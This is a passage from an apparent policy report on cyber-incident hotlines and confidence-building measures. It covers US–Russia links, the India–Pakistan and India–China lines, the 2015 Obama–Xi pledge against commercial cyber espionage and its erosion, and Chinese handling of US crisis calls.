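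Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025), Khramov says the White House unilaterally left the joint working group in March 2022 and refused to continue discussing critical infrastructure security. He does not give the invasion as the reason. Russian courts convicted eight of the REvil suspects, but the charges centred on stolen payment card data rather than the attacks that had concerned the Americans. Four received prison terms of up to six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 and were released immediately because of the time they had already spent in custody.

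### What still operates between Washington and Moscow

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were working in November 2024, when Russia used them to notify the United States shortly before firing a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed receiving the notice. Both sides wanted the Americans to know that they were not about to come under nuclear attack, and the notice served that purpose, but it did not prevent the strike.

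In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that hotlines between Moscow and Washington still worked, as Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026) ("The Hotlines Are Working") reports. He did not say whether this included the cyber arrangements. The nuclear risk reduction centres can presumably still carry a message about a cyber incident, since this needs no separate equipment. But they have lost much of the routine traffic that kept their staff in practice, because Russia stopped sending notifications under the New START treaty in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

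The status of the voice line is less certain. The 2013 agreement made the White House cybersecurity coordinator the American contact, but the White House abolished that post in May 2018. Biden later gave similar duties to a deputy national security adviser, but it isn't clear who would take a call today. There is also no public sign that the two countries' CERTs still share indicators regularly.

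Both governments could revive these links without a new agreement. Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation against cyber criminals could resume under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance if Washington wanted it. Ernest Chernukhin of the Russian foreign ministry said in November 2026 that Moscow was open to talks on information security and that some Russian and American positions were "somewhat close", according to Колиниченко (2026), in *МИД* ("Foreign Ministry"). Both offers were made through the press and commit Russia to very little.

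Experts outside government have kept up some contact. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents proposals from American and Russian specialists who began talking in Moscow in 2019 and later met online. Such groups can work out what an agreement might contain, but their members cannot speak for their governments in an emergency.

### India, Pakistan, China and other rivals

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their armies' directors-general of military operations since 1971. The two offices normally speak every week, and the generals used the line in May 2025 during the heaviest fighting between the two countries in decades.

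India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Indian general, Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain to his Pakistani counterpart, Kashif Abdullah, that the strikes were aimed at terrorists, but that the Pakistani side had brusquely rebuffed him and promised a severe response. Abdullah phoned Ghai at 3.35 pm Indian time on 10 May, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 pm. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held.

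India and Pakistan used the same hotline on 7 May and 10 May. On 7 May, Pakistan understood India's message but did not accept it. By 10 May, both governments wanted to stop fighting, and American officials had been calling both capitals to urge them to, though India denies that this was mediation. The generals then needed a quick way to agree on a time to stop, and each could order his own forces to comply.

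The agreement between India and Pakistan covered fighting on land, in the air and at sea, and public descriptions of their hotline do not mention cyber incidents. On 10 May, Pakistani media reported that a cyberattack had disabled 70 per cent of India's electricity grid, which the Indian government declared false. An Indian general could have used the hotline to tell his Pakistani counterpart that the grid was running. Volunteer hackers on both sides were also attacking websites, but the generals could hardly have ordered them to stop.

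India and China have hotlines between local commanders at several points along their disputed border, and on 25 February 2021 their foreign ministers agreed to set up their own. Three days later the American security company Recorded Future reported that a group with links to China had broken into organisations that run India's power grid. The intrusions followed a border clash in 2020 that killed at least 24 soldiers. Officials in the state of Maharashtra suspected that sabotage had caused a large blackout in Mumbai that October, while India's power minister blamed human error. China denied involvement in any hacking.

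Apart from the blackout, this closely resembles the hypothetical power company case. There is no public sign that India used any of these lines to ask China about it, and no known agreement gives them a role in cyber incidents. In April 2022, after reports of further attempts against power facilities near the border, India's foreign ministry said it had not raised the matter with China.

Russia and NATO also keep an emergency channel. A Russian deputy foreign minister said in October 2026 that it works and is used when necessary, according to RT's *Грушко подтвердил наличие канала экстренной связи России и НАТО* (2026). The two Koreas have had telephone links for decades, but North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023. South Korea could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault or a deliberate decision until the calls had gone unanswered for several days.

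## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial espionage

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither the United States nor China would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The links that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 had let officials ask about a cyber incident but did not limit what either government could do. The United States and China also promised to answer each other's requests for help, and created a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for requests that stalled. Chinese break-ins at American companies became much rarer, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement. The dialogue lapsed after 2017, and by 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of violating the agreement.

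### From the Mandiant report to the summit

In February 2013 Mandiant reported that a group it called APT1 had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. FireEye, a security company that had by then bought Mandiant, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) that the report linked the group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the intelligence committee, calling the findings "essentially correct", and Hong Lei of the Chinese foreign ministry calling such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional".

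Obama planned to press Xi on the subject at a summit in California that June. Just then Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking documents on American hacking. Press reports based on the documents later described an NSA break-in at the Chinese company Huawei. American officials replied that they spied for national security and did not pass what they found to American companies. Beijing regarded the American complaints as hypocritical, according to Segal and Laskai's Council on Foreign Relations brief, *A New Old Threat*.

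In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. It had never before charged a foreign government's staff with commercial cyber espionage. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues.

A year later the US government disclosed that intruders had taken records from its personnel office, including the background checks of 21.5 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect. He also said American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same, given the chance. The theft embarrassed the administration far more than the loss of a steel company's emails, but it was ordinary spying under the administration's own definition.

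But the administration could threaten sanctions over trade secrets. An April 2015 executive order allowed it to freeze the assets of people and companies that profited from cyber theft, and in late August the press reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against China. On 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

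### What the two governments promised

Each government published its own list of the visit's results, and the presidents did not sign a treaty. The cyber security passages in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) match almost word for word.

| Part | What the governments agreed | Limits in the wording |
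|---|---|---|
| Pledge on theft | Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks, including trade secrets and other confidential business information | Covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" |
| Requests for help | Each side should give timely answers about malicious cyber activity, help to investigate it and collect evidence, and curb activity coming from its territory | No deadline; cooperation depends on national law, and updates follow "as appropriate" |
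| Ministerial dialogue | Ministers review how promptly and how well each side answers requests, first by the end of 2015 and then twice a year | No means of settling a dispute |
| Hotline | Officials can take problems with those requests to a higher level | Presupposes a request that has run into trouble |
| Norms | Both welcome a UN expert report of July 2015 and will set up a senior experts group | No new rules |

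The pledge is a norm of conduct, and the other parts are mostly confidence-building measures. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side of the dialogue. China promised that a minister-level official would lead its side, joined by the police, the justice ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. China did not include its army, whose officers the United States had recently charged.

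The American co-chairs' *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* (U.S. Department of Justice) described the hotline as a way to address urgent issues "that have not otherwise been successfully resolved". For example, if malicious code in an American power company were sending messages to a server in China, the United States would first ask the Chinese police to investigate the server, and would use the hotline if they failed to answer. This makes sense for a stalled criminal case, but a government with only a few hours to decide whether to put its forces on alert can hardly wait for an ordinary request to fail.

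### What the pledge left out

Whether the pledge covered the code in the power company would depend on why somebody put it there. If a Chinese agency wanted turbine designs for a Chinese manufacturer, it would be breaking the agreement. If it wanted to learn how the grid worked, or to be able to shut it down in a war, the pledge would not apply. The pledge would not apply to another theft of personnel records either.

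The United States had its own reasons to accept these gaps, since a ban on spying for national security would have bound the NSA too, and no American administration was likely to agree to that. The gap for pre-positioning is harder to defend, because hidden access to a power grid is more likely than a stolen blueprint to cause a war. The UN report that both governments welcomed recommends that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure, but it doesn't clearly forbid them to break in and keep access for later use. A campaign of such intrusions, which American officials call Volt Typhoon, later became a more serious dispute than the theft of trade secrets.

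The promise to answer requests is wider than the pledge because it covers "malicious cyber activities" of any kind. The United States could therefore use it to ask about pre-positioned code, but the Ministry of State Security might be advising on the reply.

Even commercial theft is hard to define. Lincoln Daily News' *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* notes that the agreement did not restrict spying for government secrets held by private contractors. Segal and Laskai add that it might also not cover makers of technology with both civilian and military uses. A state that steals a navigation chip design can say it wanted the chip for its missiles, which may be true even if the design later reaches a company that makes car equipment.

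McConnell, in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, judged that the texts broke "no new policy ground" but gave officials a much-needed framework for practical steps. That may understate the pledge's significance, since China had earlier rejected the American distinction between commercial and other kinds of spying and now agreed to it.

China soon made the same promise to other governments. It reached a similar agreement with Britain in October 2015, and in November G20 leaders, meeting in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft. Australia and Canada obtained their own pledges from China in 2017. None of these statements included a way to check compliance, but they gave more governments grounds to complain about violations.

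### Three rounds of talks

The first ministerial dialogue took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer. The published summary does not give the deadlines. But within ten weeks of their agreement, the two rivals had settled a question that UN members were still debating in 2026.

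After the meeting, China's state news agency reported that the theft of the American personnel records was a crime committed without state backing. The Washington Post reported that China had arrested the hackers it held responsible. The American government did not publicly endorse this account. If it was true, the procedure had worked well, but the Americans had no obvious way to check.

The hotline took longer to set up. Chen (2015) reported in *Consensus reached on cybercrime* that it would connect officials up to the level of ministers and vice-ministers. In December 2015 the two sides had yet to decide what it was for and how it would work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) records that they agreed on a work plan in Beijing the following June and planned a test before September. Federal Times' *US, China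 hold third dialogue on jointly battling cybercrime* dates the launch to after the June meeting, so the hotline took more than eight months to set up.

At the third round, in December 2016, the ministers welcomed the launch and promised to review the hotline's use. They also planned to keep a joint status report on criminal cases and to regularly exchange malicious internet addresses and software samples. CRIEnglish's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016) reports that the Chinese co-chair, Guo Shengkun, said the dialogue had produced "tangible results".

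Much of the practical work concerned email fraud, child abuse images and online sales of guns and synthetic drugs, which police in both countries wanted to stop. The ministers repeated the pledge on trade secrets, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) does not mention any case of state-backed theft. The ministers also recommended meeting "each year", although the presidents had promised two meetings a year.

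### What the security companies counted

The best-known evidence on compliance is a June 2016 FireEye study of 72 groups that the company suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese state interests. FireEye used Mandiant's investigations, its managed security service and data from its products to count network compromises from early 2013 to May 2016. It defined a compromise as successful remote entry into a victim's network. It found 262 compromises, of which 182 affected American organisations and 80 organisations in 25 other places.

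Three sources describe the same steep decline in Chinese cyber espionage. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a fall from more than 70 cases in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Segal and Laskai give a fall from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the fall at 90 per cent in two years.

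FireEye's monthly figures, though, are counts of active compromises, not new break-ins. At sixty or seventy a month, they would soon add up to more than 262 if each compromise appeared only once, so an intrusion that lasted a year must be counted in many months. If companies got better at finding and expelling intruders, the figures would fall even if the number of new break-ins stayed the same.

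The counts for the last months on the chart are also probably too low. Mandiant reported that the typical victim in 2015 took 146 days to discover an intrusion, so FireEye could not yet have known about many of the break-ins of early 2016. This delay exaggerates the end of the decline but can't explain its beginning, which FireEye dates to mid-2014, two years before it published.

A security company also sees only its own customers and the victims who call it in. FireEye acknowledged that its view varied by region but thought it gave "a reasonable representation of Chinese cyber activity". Most of its cases were American, so its figures for the rest of the world are much less reliable. Attackers who stop using tools the company recognises may vanish from its data while remaining in the victim's network. In 2025 Google's researchers described suspected Chinese intruders who had stayed an average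 of 393 days in the networks of victims including American law firms and technology companies.

Better counting would not establish whether China kept its promise, because the pledge depends on intent. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor-related firms, but FireEye did not see them take anything. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. FireEye noted that such data could have military or commercial uses, and that outsiders can't tell which applies without knowing who ends up using it.

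CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported violations within weeks. Its software had blocked intrusions at five technology and two pharmaceutical companies, starting on 26 September 2015, the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike's timeline, which the company described as incomplete, listed eleven attempts (Addady, 2015). Its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, linked the hackers to the Chinese government partly through the servers and software they used, including a program called Derusbi.

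Critics challenged both steps of the argument. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, disputed the attribution and thought the Chinese government might well be keeping its word. The blog emptywheel (2015) argued that CrowdStrike had not proved economic espionage. The second objection is stronger, because CrowdStrike stopped the intruders before they took any data, so nobody could tell what they were after or whom it would have helped. Three weeks was also a short time for a large bureaucracy to call off existing operations. The attempts show that the announcement did not stop every group at once, but few people had expected it to.

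### Why the activity fell

The decline was already under way in mid-2014, so the 2015 agreement cannot have started it. At most, the agreement deepened the decline or kept activity low afterwards.

American pressure fits the timing better. The Justice Department charged the five officers in May 2014, just before FireEye's count began to drop. Mandiant's report had no comparable effect on the count, which was about sixty in the month the report came out and, fourteen months later, over seventy. If the Americans influenced Chinese behaviour in 2014, criminal charges against named officers probably mattered more than publicity. The threat of sanctions came too late to explain the start of the decline, but it fits a further drop that FireEye saw shortly before Xi's visit. The threat also best explains why Beijing wanted an agreement.

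Xi was reorganising the army's cyber forces in the same period. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leading group on internet security, and that June the army opened a cyber intelligence research centre. The main change, which moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015. The reorganisation could have disrupted operations everywhere, which would explain why FireEye saw a decline in other countries as well as the United States. But the evidence for a decline outside the United States comes from 80 cases over more than three years.

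The anti-corruption campaign could have had a similar effect. The contributors to the 2018 roundtable on Buchanan's book noted that some army hackers also worked for themselves. Officers who sold stolen data on the side had good reason to stop once Xi began prosecuting generals. In June 2014 the Communist Party expelled Xu Caihou, who had been one of the army's two most senior officers. The timing fits this explanation too, but nobody outside China can tell how many break-ins were for private gain.

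The theft may also have continued through hackers who were harder to detect. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy quoted in MIT Technology Review, described a move away from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers took everything and sorted it later. Army hackers had been careless, logging in to personal Facebook accounts from their attack servers. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have been moving this work to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, and may have used the agreement to get diplomatic credit for changes it had already planned.

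If Beijing did this, investigators should later have found thefts from the quiet period, and they did. American prosecutors say that employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, stole files on satellite navigation from the American firm Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. They also say that since about 2014 a group known as APT10 had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers. An intruder who enters through such a supplier looks like a trusted technician to the client, so a count of break-ins at the client could easily miss the intrusion. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* describes the more selective attacks that the company saw by late 2017, including an attempt on a think tank that seemed aimed at one military research project.

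The switch was uneven. FireEye found no coordinated change in tactics, and one group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies in three countries from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another group stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but kept attacking Taiwan, India and Japan, sometimes through American servers. Segal and Laskai report that Chinese attacks in Southeast Asia increased in 2015. This pattern is difficult to explain by reorganisation or corruption alone, and suggests that somebody wanted fewer incidents with the United States in particular.

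The fall was probably partly real. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November 2018 that attacks had dropped "dramatically" after the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post. The NSA can see much more than a security company, and Joyce was accusing China of violations at the time, so he had no reason to flatter it. Internal reform and the indictments probably started the decline, and the threat of sanctions then led China to commit to it publicly. That promise gave China somewhat more reason not to let easily detected theft resume while relations were good.

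### How the agreement eroded

In April 2017 Trump and Xi replaced the ministerial dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cyber security. The new dialogue was held only once, in October, when both sides promised to keep carrying out the 2015 agreement and to maintain the hotline. That November the United States charged three people from Boyusec over the thefts from Trimble, Siemens and Moody's Analytics, but did not publicly accuse the Chinese state of directing the thefts.

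The accusations against the Chinese government became official in March 2018, when the US Trade Representative finished an investigation into China's technology policies. Asia Times quotes its conclusion that China had "conducted and supported cyber intrusions into US commercial networks" for over a decade. Trump adopted this as the fourth finding of a presidential memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) and used the findings to justify tariffs. China's compliance with the pledge was now an issue in a trade war, and China could no longer expect good relations in return for restraint.

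In November Joyce said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. On 20 December the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against two members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. It said they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the city's bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The group allegedly took data from more than 45 technology companies and reached a computer services provider's clients in at least twelve countries. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the activity violated China's commitment. Britain joined in the accusation and said the activity also went against China's promises to Britain and the G20.

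Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return to commercial theft. Beijing may never have meant to give it up, or it may have been reacting to tariffs and investment restrictions. The Trimble and APT10 cases support the first explanation for at least some operators, because the intrusions in both cases began before Trump took office. The trade war may still explain the wider return that companies reported in 2018.

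The next large dispute barely fell under the 2015 agreement. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Hafnium was using previously unknown flaws in its Exchange email software. Hafnium and others who quickly copied it broke into tens of thousands of organisations. The group's usual targets included disease researchers, law firms, defence contractors and think tanks, so it probably had several purposes. In July the United States, the EU, Britain, NATO and others condemned the attacks, and the American government attributed them to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The same day, it charged three officers of the ministry and a contractor over a separate campaign that included stealing trade secrets. Britain called on China to reaffirm its 2015 pledge.

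China has consistently denied such charges and made accusations of its own. It called the APT10 allegations groundless and the prosecution "a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations", according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. In 2021 foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian dismissed the Exchange accusations as fabricated and said the United States was the world's largest source of cyberattacks. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they described as NSA operatives, whom they accused of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games.

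Most of the Chinese accusations concern espionage or sabotage, which the 2015 pledge does not cover. An exception came in December 2024, when China's CNCERT said that a suspected American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology companies. CNCERT did not show that any American company had received them. When the United States accuses China, it must likewise show that Chinese companies benefited, which its prosecutors often find harder to prove than the theft itself.

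Neither government is known to have renounced the pledge. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen whom American prosecutors accuse of joining the Exchange attacks and stealing COVID-19 research on the orders of state security officers in Shanghai. Later that month Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers, including a group with a history of stealing intellectual property, were exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software. Meanwhile, the threat of sanctions, the main source of American leverage in 2015, had weakened. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had dropped plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over attacks on telephone companies, to protect a trade truce with China. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but there is no public sign that they have revived the ministerial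 dialogue on cybercrime.

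## How US–China crisis lines have been used

The United States and China have set up three direct lines since 1998, linking their presidents, defence ministries and cybercrime officials. Staff readily answer the defence line for tests and holiday greetings, but in a crisis China has usually refused to talk or replied late. Chinese officials came closest to discussing intrusions into American infrastructure at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, but what they meant is disputed.

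### The lines and who answers them

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the first line to April 1998, when the two foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between the presidents. The link went into operation during Clinton's visit to China that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* dates the Pentagon's announcement of the defence link to 29 February 2008, after years of talks. The table also includes calls between regional commanders, which have no permanent line, but omits the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026.

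| Line | Date | Who is at each end | Known use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' telephone link | 1998 | The two presidents | China's president would not take Clinton's call for several days in 1999 |
| Defence telephone link | 2008; video added in 2015 | The Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry | A reassurance in 2020; a refused call in 2023 |
| Cybercrime hotline | Promised in 2015, launched in 2016 | Law-enforcement and security officials, up to ministers | None known |
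| Theatre commanders' calls | First call in September 2024 | US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Southern Theatre Command | None known |

A call on the defence link can take days to arrange. Knickmeyer (2023) explains in *'It just rang'* that one capital sends the other a request for an encrypted call or video conference between senior officials. The other side has 48 hours or more to respond, though nothing prevents the officials from talking at once. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for their holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen". By this account, the line could pass a communications check and still fail when the two sides needed to discuss something sensitive.

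Other routes have not been much faster. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, and President Bush tried and failed twelve times to reach Jiang Zemin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. China's foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer the American ambassador. When Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in March 2009, a former navy adviser said an American call "just rang", and officials from the two militaries did not speak until about a day later. In August 2022, during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

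The exception came in autumn 2020, when Beijing feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the presidential election. Milley used the defence link to tell his counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of Beijing's fears. China badly wanted this reassurance and did not have to concede anything to receive it.

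### The balloon call of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States over several days. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian craft for weather research. Within hours of the shooting, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, hoping to explain it and ease tensions.

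Wei declined the US request for a phone call. The Pentagon said on 7 February that lines between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this" (Ruwitch, 2023, *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*). Two days later Tan Kefei, the Chinese ministry's spokesman, explained the refusal by saying that the United States had used force and so "did not create the due atmosphere" for talks between the militaries (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

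China received the request for this call and turned it down, although press reports often describe the call as unanswered. Austin therefore knew that his message had arrived, but not whether China planned to retaliate. China publicly explained its refusal five days after the shooting, by which time a real military crisis could have been over. No clash followed, so the refusal did little visible harm.

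The United States had also made contact depend on politics that week, cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing because of the balloon. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen both sides as withholding contact to show displeasure, although a diplomatic visit is not an emergency line and Washington kept asking for the military call.

### The Geneva meeting of December 2024

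The Volt Typhoon intruders had entered American communications, energy, transport and other networks, and in one case stayed in the electric grid for 300 days. American officials raised the intrusions with China well before Geneva. The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says* quotes Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, who had travelled to China with Blinken in April 2024.

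According to CPO Magazine, Fick also led the American side in Geneva that December, and Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, made the key remarks. The Wall Street Journal described the meeting the following year. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* relays the Journal's account, in which the Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The Americans took them to mean that the intrusions were a response to US support for Taiwan, and concluded that China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a war over the island.

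This account comes from unnamed people on the American side, and headlines that report an admission overstate it. Wang admits nothing in his own public version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Takes an Interview* (2025). He says China told the Biden administration that it rejected American accusations over specific cases made "without providing any evidence", and that it complained of American attacks on Chinese telecommunications, finance and transport. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, since an official can reject blame for an intrusion and still hint at why somebody might have carried it out.

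Wang also said that China had explained to the Americans how its law defines critical infrastructure. That is a transparency measure much like the OSCE's, and it received far less attention than the supposed confession.

Even if the Americans understood the hint correctly, it is unclear what the intruders were originally meant to do. They worked hard to stay hidden, which suggests preparation for wartime sabotage rather than an attempt to frighten the United States, since a threat works only if the opponent knows about it. China may have planned for sabotage and decided to use the access as a threat only after the Americans found the Volt Typhoon intruders. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in January 2025 that the United States had in turn sent "clear messages" about how it would respond to any disruption. By then the two governments were exchanging warnings rather than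 clearing up a mistake.

The exchange was a very slow way to learn an intruder's purpose. Microsoft had publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023, about nineteen months before the Geneva meeting. In the power company example, even a frank answer would have come far too late.

### Two ideas of a hotline

American officials regard a hotline as a safety device and want it open above all when relations are bad. They have in mind the Cold War line to Moscow, which kept working while the two countries were enemies. Chinese officials more often treat contact as something that good relations make possible. They see American policy, especially on Taiwan, as the source of instability, and think a hotline does nothing to change that policy.

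They also suspect that a reliable line would make American forces bolder. Freeman and McFarland's title refers to this worry by comparing it to drivers who may drive faster because they trust their seat belts. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* gives the example of American surveillance flights near the Chinese coast. If generals could settle a collision by telephone the same afternoon, the flights would carry less risk for Washington and be more likely to continue.

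China's refusal to take calls does not seem to have achieved much, though its worry that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to come closer is reasonable. American ships and aircraft still operated near China after two decades of calls that went unanswered or were answered late. They might have come closer if the line had worked better, but nobody can check this. The argument also partly reverses for cyber operations. In the Volt Typhoon case, China was the accused intruder, so Washington had reason to fear that a line would let Beijing explain away a discovery.

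Some Chinese scholars see silence as useful. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief, writes that China delays and refuses calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure to prevent accidental escalation". On this view, the uncertainty makes the other side more careful. Others want more lines. Hu Bo of Peking University has proposed one between theatre commands, and Liu Mei one between coast guards. Hu also argues that the Soviet comparison misleads Americans, because China is militarily weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open.

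China does accept hotlines with some other countries. Its officers on the Indian border can call their counterparts immediately, without the 48-hour procedure, and it has agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam. But it has ignored calls from the Philippines during their disputes at sea. China Brief takes this pattern as evidence that Beijing uses hotlines to signal its view of a relationship, though the hotlines on the Indian border have stayed in use while relations were very bad. They may survive because they connect local officers who deal with small, frequent incidents.

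### Who is allowed to answer

A Chinese officer could rarely answer an American call immediately, even if he wanted to. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has agreed on a response with the relevant parts of the party and state, which can take days. A junior official who spoke without approval could be accused of being under foreign influence. An American commander has considerably more freedom to pick up the phone.

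The official who answers may also lack the authority to act. When China Brief published its study in 2024, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. His role was military diplomacy, so he could have passed on a message from the American defence secretary, but he could not have ordered a ship to turn back or a hacking unit to leave a power grid's network.

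The twelve-hour delay in 2001 may have been a deliberate snub, or simply the time that several offices needed to agree on wording. China Brief considers the silences deliberate rather than a result of incompetence. But it also describes a system in which setting up a call takes several approvals, so some delay would occur even if Beijing wanted to talk.

### The unsigned memorandum of 2026

Chinese leaders have often been more willing to negotiate about crisis lines after a crisis than to use them during one. The talks on the presidential link followed a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. In 2020, a year of bitter disputes, the two militaries set up a working group on crisis communication. The two sides resumed military talks after a further break in contact. But Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister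 declined a meeting with Austin in November 2024.

The latest round began in November 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

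The working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. It was the group's fourth meeting in six years, although the Americans call the talks annual. Officials discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but the American summary does not mention the memorandum. The Chinese defence ministry spoke of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

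In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the talks were moving slowly because of divisions inside the American administration. Negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records that the presidents met there on 19 November, but by early December there was no public sign that anyone had signed the memorandum. Neither government has published a draft, so it is not known which offices the memorandum would connect, whether it covers cyber operations, or whether it sets a time limit for replies, which would be a real change if it were much shorter than 48 hours.

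Ordinary military contacts were meanwhile going fairly well. In late summer the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, Samuel Paparo, met Yang Zhibin, head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, for the first time, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Naval officers held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Such meetings help officers get to know each other, but China has suspended military contacts before when relations worsened.

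### What an unanswered call tells the caller

China Brief proposes that Beijing responds when it is worried and stays silent when it sees no immediate danger of escalation. The calls of 2020 and 2023 fit this rule. If the rule were dependable, silence would be mildly reassuring.

This interpretation rests on few cases, and Wang Xue's account of silence as a form of pressure suggests the opposite. A government that ignores a call may be angry, undecided or preparing to attack. In a cyber incident, it may also not know what happened.

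How much a caller should infer from silence depends on how often an innocent government would have answered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing would never answer a question about code it had planted and would ignore nine out of ten questions about code it had not. Silence would then raise the odds that China is responsible by only about a ninth. But if American officials believed that an innocent China would answer half the time, they would conclude that the same silence doubled the odds, treating China's habit of not answering as evidence of guilt.

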